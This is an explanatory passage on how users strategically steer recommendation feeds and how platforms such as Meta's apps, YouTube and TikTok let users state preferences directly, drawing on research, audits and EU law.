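Separate corrections for different groups would help somewhat, but as Cen and colleagues point out, two people who value a video equally may treat it differently because they understand the algorithm differently. People also steer in opposite directions. If half the users overstate their interest in politics by 20 points and the other half understate it by 20, the average distortion is zero, and a platform that corrected for the average would still misread every user by 20 points. Minorities are especially exposed to this error. In the example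 above with a small minority, only minority users distort their behavior, so the population average is close to zero and is a poor estimate of their distortion.

When users know that the service corrects for steering, honest people also have a reason to start steering. The housemate who wants 80 has to report 88 if the service will subtract 8. Before the correction, she was the kind of user a platform should most want to keep, because it could take her answer literally.

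### Steering other people's feeds

The users in these models affect others as a side effect of looking after themselves, but some real users do it on purpose. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 57 of 100 users believed that their interactions affect what others see, and 32 had tried to influence this. Twenty had interacted with an item so that others would see it, and 20 had avoided one so that others would not; some had done both. Of those who had promoted something, 16 wanted to help sources they liked or morally supported. One person liked, shared, saved and commented on a stranger's fundraising video so that more people would see it.

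Campaigns on TikTok to promote authors from marginalized groups prompted Fedorova and colleagues to develop a theory of when such efforts succeed. They imagine users' ratings as a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A platform can't learn the whole table, so it keeps only the patterns above a certain strength.

For example, suppose 25 popular books have 36 fans each and one niche book has four. Every reader rates their own favorite 5 and everything else 0. (These numbers are invented, but they meet the theorem's conditions.) The strength of a pattern, or singular value, is here the rating times the square root of the number of fans, which gives 30 for each popular book and 10 for the niche one. If the platform drops every pattern with a strength below 20, it learns nothing about the niche book, and that book's four fans get a popular book they don't want. The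 paper proves that this happens in general when everyone rates honestly and the cutoff falls between the strengths for popular and niche books.

Now 100 of the 900 other readers, four fans of each popular book, rate the niche book 4 although they have no interest in it. The weakest pattern in the table rises to about 27, so the platform keeps every pattern. The niche book's four fans get their book, the 100 helpers still get their own favorites because they rate those 5, and nobody is worse off. With only ten helpers, the niche book's pattern would have a strength of about 16 and the platform would still drop it. If the helpers had rated the niche book 6, the platform would have started recommending it to them too.

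So honest ratings aren't always best for users as a whole, and a platform that prevented every insincere rating would block this improvement. Fedorova and colleagues add that the platform also gains, whether it cares about accurate recommendations or total engagement, so ratings that users intend as a protest can benefit it.

They also ran a simulation with data from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to recommend two out of four books to each reader. It did well overall but often overlooked niche authors. Depending on the author, it recommended the niche book to between 7 and 58 percent of the test readers who had chosen it. They then altered the training data as if 80 percent of the readers of popular books had each added a niche book to their shelves and interacted with one earlier book by a niche author.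 The figures rose to between 90 and 100 percent, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

The test conditions favor the campaigners. A real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80 percent of mainstream readers, though the researchers expect that fewer would be enough. Only 10 to 26 test readers had chosen each niche author's book. The theory also gives each person a single recommendation, so the niche book displaces only something its fans didn't want, but on a shared chart or front page, promoting one author means demoting another.

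### How far a user's say extends

People with worse motives can use the same techniques to hide a book that others would love instead of promoting it. Fedorova and colleagues mention bots and coordinated negative reviews as cases their model could cover. If we should respect restraint because people should govern themselves, we need to know how much of this behavior that principle supports.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1970s that a utilitarian, who wants to satisfy people's preferences overall, should still exclude antisocial ones such as malice, envy and sadism. Utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill toward them, and goodwill toward one person doesn't require helping him hurt another. On this view, a user who skips a comedian's clips in the hope of ruining her career has no claim to the platform's help, even if he has thought it over calmly and fully endorses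 his wish.

Some harmless-looking preferences about others also cause trouble. Suppose the five housemates have separate accounts, so each can have the feed they want. The one at 80 thinks the others should watch more lectures too, and she rates videos accordingly. If the service pools the ratings, her preferences count in all five feeds, while those of housemates who rate only for themselves count mainly in their own. This is a reason to exclude preferences about other people's feeds, even well-meant ones. But that rule would also exclude the 100 readers who helped four strangers find a book, whereas Harsanyi's list would keep them because it excludes only ill will.

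A platform can't apply Harsanyi's list anyway, because the list is about motives and the platform sees only behavior. Of the 20 people in the survey who had avoided content to keep it from others, eight described filtering out something they considered harmful, and seven mentioned politics. One had ignored a sensational news post to avoid spreading misinformation. Someone who ignored an accurate story to hide it because it embarrassed his party would have left the same record.

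The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers a way around this in "Laundering Preferences" (1986). He distinguishes between refusing to count a preference and counting it but refusing to act on some of the results. The second approach doesn't require a platform to know users' motives. For instance, the platform could let people's behavior add items to the feeds of others who are likely to want them, but not remove items from the feeds of people who have shown they want them. The 100 readers would then succeed. The man hiding the embarrassing story and the person worried about misinformation would each remove items only from their own feeds. If a post is false and dangerous, the platform can limit it under a public rule that the post's defenders can contest, which is fairer than limiting it because of a few hundred silent skips.

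Goodin also thought that people can have their own reasons for wanting some of their preferences left out. The gossip viewer, for example, asks an app to ignore her taste for gossip. She can waive that preference only for herself, not for people who resemble her. An app can respect both her request and their preferences by using her skips in full for her own feed and giving them little or no weight when it predicts what others want.

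This is a drawback for new users, because the app knows only whom they resemble. If it ignores the skips of people who are trying to watch less gossip, it will predict that a newcomer wants as much gossip as those people find tempting, though some newcomers will also be trying to watch less. Counting the skips isn't neutral either, because it assumes that the newcomer shares those people's restraint. The app could show newcomers a few clips of each kind and quickly start basing its predictions on their own behavior, so that other people's choices shape their feeds for days rather than years.

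If a company can't give people separate versions of a system, each user's preference is only one among many. The woman learning to program may ask for hints because she endorses learning that way, and nobody should count her as preferring the solutions she is tempted to copy. But the engineer's preference for finished code counts as much as hers, even if he has never reflected on it. If the company can add a tutoring setting, it doesn't have to choose between them.

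## Letting users state what they want directly

With a tutoring setting, the woman learning to program can ask for hints instead of marking down complete solutions to get them. The company no longer has to work out why someone who keeps copying solutions also rates them as bad. A feed could take requests too. If the gossip viewer could write "no celebrity gossip" and the app acted on it, she could open a clip from a friend without worrying about tomorrow's feed. The app's developers would not need to guess whether she skipped clips out of boredom, embarrassment or self-control.

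All this assumes that the app does what she asks. A company whose app maximizes viewing time may have little reason to let it.

### What a button can do on an app that maximizes viewing time

Shirali's model shows how much a request can achieve on such an app. In the earlier example, where a gossip clip holds the user for 10 minutes and a documentary for 4, the platform prefers to show her documentaries only if she opens fewer than 40 percent of the gossip clips.

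Skipping tells the platform what kind of user she is and also makes gossip less profitable, but she loses the clips she skips. Suppose a gossip clip is worth 4 to her and a documentary 5. Most users like gossip, so the platform starts with gossip, and since gossip fans never skip it, one skip is enough to identify her. She gives up 4 once and gains 1 on every later item. As before, γ is the factor by which each later item counts for less. Shirali proves that she will hold back only if

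1/(1 − γ) > r_b/(r_b − r_a) = 5/(5 − 4) = 5

Here r_a is the value of the tempting item and r_b the value of the rewarding one. The left side is her effective horizon, roughly the number of items she takes into account. At γ = 0.8 it is exactly 5, and her later gains total 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4, equal to what she gave up. If a documentary were worth only 4.1 to her, she would need a horizon of 41 items. A user whose horizon is long enough loses a fixed amount while she trains the platform, whereas a user whose horizon is too short loses a little on every item for as long as she uses the app.

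Now add a button for showing disinterest, which costs her 0.1 in effort and identifies her at once. She still has to keep her rate of opening gossip just under 40 percent, because otherwise the platform would earn more from gossip even after identifying her correctly. On average she gives up 60 percent of the first clip's value plus the effort, or 2.4 + 0.1 = 2.5 instead of 4. The critical horizon becomes

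(r_b − 0.4 × r_a + c)/(r_b − r_a) = (5 − 1.6 + 0.1)/1 = 3.5

where c is the cost of the signal. A cheaper button shortens the horizon a little more, and one that cost her 1.6 or more would be no help.

The button therefore makes restraint easier but doesn't replace it. If she would open every gossip clip she saw, this platform would have no reason to act on her request, however clearly she made it. So the platform has the least reason to act on requests from the people who most need help against temptation. A company that wants to help them has to accept less viewing time, which means giving the algorithm a different goal. Shirali mentions long-term returns and users' enrichment as possible goals.

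These horizons apply when users like her are too few to affect what the platform shows by default. If enough people want documentaries and hold back from gossip, the platform starts with documentaries and nobody has to skip anything.

### The controls of 2025 and 2026

Since late 2025, Meta has added ways to type requests into its apps Instagram, Threads and Facebook. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) presented "Your Algorithm" in December for Reels, the app's short videos. Instagram extended it to the Explore tab in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations, and they can ask for more or less of a topic or add a new one. A label such as "From Running" marks posts that appear because of one of these interests. Users can also name topics they never want to see in Reels,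 according to MediaPost's *Instagram Enables More User Control Over Reels Feed*.

On Threads, a user can write a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of, and the app adjusts her feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives examples of temporary requests, such as more posts during a live basketball game or fewer about a TV show that someone hasn't caught up on. Threads later added a private version called "Your Algo". The Indian Express reports that it lets users choose a period between one day and one week.

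Facebook followed in October 2026. Users can manage a list of topics, and after they tap "Interested" or "Not interested," Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked and let them answer in their own words. Meta promises in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that recommendations will change within the same session. Digital Trends' *Facebook wants users to train its algorithm instead of fighting it* illustrates the feature with a request for more videos about building PCs and fewer celebrity gossip clips, which is nearly the same as our gossip viewer's request.

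In *Threads Tests 'Dear Algo' Feature*, Gamble counts TikTok's "Manage Topics", which offers sliders for a fixed list of broad topics, as part of the same trend. TikTok says moving a slider changes how often a topic appears but doesn't remove it.

| Control | What the user provides | How long it lasts | Can behavior outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | Topics to see more or less of | No end date announced | Not disclosed |
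| Threads, "Dear Algo" | A public request | Three days | Not disclosed |
| Threads, "Your Algo" | A private request | One day to one week | Not disclosed |
| Facebook, "Your algorithm" | Topics and free-text feedback | No end date announced | Facebook combines the two, with undisclosed weights |
| TikTok, "Manage Topics" | Slider positions for broad topics | No end date announced | Not disclosed; the topic can still appear |

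The last column matters most to someone who is resisting temptation. Meta writes that Facebook's ranking combines users' text "with everything we already understand about what you enjoy", and most of that understanding comes from engagement. The simplified formula from Brown's paper shows how engagement can override a request. With the numbers used earlier, a gossip clip scored 2.55 and a documentary 1.66. Suppose a user asks for less gossip and the app halves the score of gossip clips, to about 1.28, which puts documentaries ahead. She then gives in on a few bad nights, and her expected viewing time for gossip rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The full score rises to 3.75, half of that is 1.88, and gossip ranks first again although she never withdrew her request. If she had asked for no gossip at all and the app had excluded it, her viewing could not have brought it back.

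Another problem is that requests expire. Three days is long enough for a basketball game, but the gossip viewer's resolution is for the foreseeable future, and on Threads she would have to renew her request at least once a week. If she renewed it on time in 95 percent of weeks, she would have only a 7 percent chance of getting through a year without a gap. During a gap, her feed would again depend on all the app's other information about her. Social Media Today advises people who like the temporary result to follow more users and topics, but this only helps those who want to see more of a subject, not less.

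Temporary requests make sense for wishes that depend on the occasion. Shirali describes a man who wants calm music while he works and finds his favorite singer's songs distracting. In the evening, he wants to hear those songs. A request he makes at work should expire at the end of the working day.

PPC Land notes that Meta didn't say whether "Dear Algo" requests also feed into long-term profiles or advertising. This matters to people who steer to keep the system from drawing conclusions about them. If the company stores the request, someone who skips videos about an illness to keep it out of her profile would gain nothing by naming the illness in a request.

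### Do the controls work, and do people use them?

Researchers have tested older controls more thoroughly than these. *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study by the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls using data from 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups that determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. It then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of such recommendations, removing the video from the watch history 29 percent, a dislike 12 percent, and "Not interested" 11 percent.

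YouTube replied that it doesn't intend its controls to filter out whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. The reply is a fair criticism of the measure, since someone who rejects one video about a war may be glad to see another. But YouTube is also deciding for people who do want the whole topic gone.

A later audit found the same "Not interested" button much more effective. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick used automated accounts that each watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly used a single method to get rid of them. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, but no method had much effect on the suggestions next to a video.

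The two studies counted different things, and YouTube may have changed between them. The automated accounts also behaved more consistently than people do. They pressed "Not interested" repeatedly and did not go back to watching the topic, whereas the gossip viewer may press it in the morning and still watch gossip that night. Neither study measured how many lapses it takes to cancel a request.

In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, Liu and his coauthors found that 44 percent didn't know about the "Not interested" button. Most of those who knew about it had used it, so low awareness may explain more of the low use than indifference does. In another article, Social Media Today predicts that most people won't use Instagram's "Your Algorithm" either, but offers no figures. It also points out a risk for Instagram, that people who choose their own topics might watch fewer Reels.

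Companies may judge tools that let users state what they want by whether they increase viewing time. Meta's *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) reports that tailoring recommendations to what people save has increased viewing time. That is good for users who want help finding things, but someone who asks for less gossip may get what they want by watching less. If a company keeps only the controls that raise viewing time, it will tend to keep the ones that let users ask for more of something and neglect the ones that let them ask for less.

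None of this evidence covers the controls that Meta introduced in 2025 and 2026. An outside team could test them with automated accounts that first watch a lot of gossip clips and then ask to see none. After that, a third of the accounts would never open a gossip clip, a third would open one in ten, and a third would open half. If gossip returned only to the accounts that opened it, the system would be giving more weight to behavior than to the request, and comparing the groups would show how quickly that happens.

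### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates feeds in two articles. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must list the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app where the ranking appears.

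Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests. The usual example of a version without profiling is a list of recent posts from accounts the user follows.

Neither article requires a platform to accept requests in words or to put them ahead of clicks. The option without profiling protects the gossip viewer from an app that exploits her midnight viewing, but a chronological list isn't based on her considered wishes any more than on her impulses, so she will still see gossip if the accounts she follows post it. Article 27 may help her more. Once requests become one of the most significant criteria in a ranking, the platform has to disclose that and explain why they matter as much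 as they do. The "Not disclosed" entries in the table would then be hard to justify in Europe, although a platform might satisfy the law with a general explanation that leaves out how many clicks undo a request.

In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch Facebook and Instagram users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. Meta said it would appeal. The case was about the choice of a ranking system, but the reasoning applies equally well to a request for no gossip. A user who has to keep repeating a choice the company doesn't want her to make has little control over her feed.

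### When the request is unreliable

People's statements about what they want can also mislead. Some people request what they wish they wanted, like the customers who ordered worthy films and didn't watch them. Others may write requests to impress an audience, since "Dear Algo" posts are public and Instagram lets people share their list of interests with their followers. Someone whose colleagues will read his request may ask for more posts about economics while hoping the app keeps showing him wrestling. Making requests private removes most of this pressure, but a jealous partner who checks a phone can still read a list of topics more easily than he can interpret a pattern of skips.

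Requests also go out of date. If the gossip viewer once asked for no gossip, she may have forgotten the request two years later and think the app has become dull. Labels like Instagram's "From Running" show why a post appeared, but they can't mark posts that a request has removed. An app could list a user's requests in one place and show how many posts each has removed in the past month.

Words need interpretation too. "Less celebrity gossip" might or might not cover a long interview with an actor about a divorce, and "less" might mean half as much or almost none. A language model has to fill in these details, so the app is still guessing what the user wants. But she wrote the sentence to be understood, and the app can ask her what she meant.

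Users may also start to steer with their requests. Suppose gossip makes up 40 percent of a user's feed and she would like 10 percent, but the app responds to "less" by halving the share to 20. She learns to write "none". The app then detects that people who write "none" still open some gossip clips, so it starts treating "none" as "less", and people who really want none can no longer say so. A request can replace distorted clicks only if it has the effect it describes. If she could set each topic's share with a slider, and the app kept to it, she would have no reason to exaggerate.

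A typed request can also come from an impulse, though companies present typing as the deliberate alternative to clicking. At midnight, the gossip viewer can type "show me celebrity gossip" as easily as she can tap a clip, and Facebook says its tool will respond within the same session. With an AI assistant, users usually state both conflicting preferences in words. The woman learning to program writes in September that she wants only hints. In November, an hour before a deadline, she writes "just give me the code". If the assistant's rule is to follow the user's request, it still has to decide which of the two to follow. It could ask her in September what to do when a deadline is close, because she can foresee the situation and may want an exception.

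Finally, people can't ask for what they haven't thought of, which is why Brown worried about self-discovery. Threads partly addresses this by letting users repost someone else's request and try the resulting feed for three days.

### When requests and clicks conflict

Suppose the gossip viewer has asked the app not to show her gossip, but a few clips still reach her because friends send them or the app misclassifies them. She opens some. The app could follow her request, follow her clicks, or ask her again. Which rule serves her best depends on why she opened the clips.

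| Why she opened them | The request wins | The clicks win | The app asks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gave in but still wants none | She keeps the feed she wants | Gossip returns against her wishes | She keeps her feed but has to answer a question |
| She has changed her mind | She misses gossip until she edits the request | She gets the feed she now wants | She gets it after answering |
| She asked for show and always wanted gossip | She gets a feed she doesn't enjoy | She gets gossip | She gets it if she answers honestly in private |

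If the app follows clicks over the request, two of the three people get what they want, but the person to whom the control matters most does not. She made the request because she expected to click on gossip, so an app that cancels it when she clicks is no more use to her than an ordinary feed. Following the request protects her, and the others can get gossip back by editing theirs, if they remember it and the setting is easy to find.

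Asking again works for all three if the app doesn't ask too often. With the numbers used earlier, asking is worthwhile when the probability that she no longer stands by her request is between 0.2 and 0.95. If, as before, 8 percent of resolutions lapse each month, that probability passes 0.2 in the third month, even if she never opens a gossip clip. Asking every three months would therefore be reasonable.

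Clicks can justify asking her sooner whether her request still stands. Suppose she made it a month ago, so the probability that she has changed her mind is 0.08. People who still stand by such a request open 10 percent of the gossip clips that reach them, and people who have changed their minds open half. After she opens one clip, the probability rises to 0.30, which is high enough to ask her but far too low to bring gossip back without asking. She would have to open four clips in a row for the probability to pass 0.95. That calculation treats each clip as separate evidence, but four clips opened on one tired evening may all come from a single lapse, so an app should count such an evening once.

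The time and wording of the question also matter. If the app asks at midnight, right after a clip, her answer is likely to reflect the impulse. It should ask the next morning and explain how each answer will affect her feed. A company that earns more when she says yes might also repeat the question until she does. Once she confirms her request, the app should stop treating earlier clicks as a reason to ask again. It should wait for the next regular reminder unless her behavior changes noticeably.

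Requests for more of something need a different rule. If a user asks for less gossip and then clicks on it, the app learns little, because that temptation was the reason she asked. It learns more if she asks for more documentaries and then skips them for six weeks, because she presumably expected to watch them. Perhaps the app chose the wrong documentaries, or she is too tired on weekdays, or she has found that she doesn't like them much. The app could cut back on documentaries sooner than it would bring back gossip, and ask her which explanation is right. It shouldn't fill the space with gossip, because skipping documentaries doesn't cancel her separate request to see less of it.

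Sometimes an app can satisfy both wishes by keeping them apart. Meta's *User Control* describes how Threads lets people create custom feeds for topics they select. The gossip viewer could have a main feed without celebrities and a separate gossip feed, as long as what she watches there doesn't affect the main one. Like a Saturday digest, this would be better for someone who enjoys gossip in small amounts than for someone trying to give it up.
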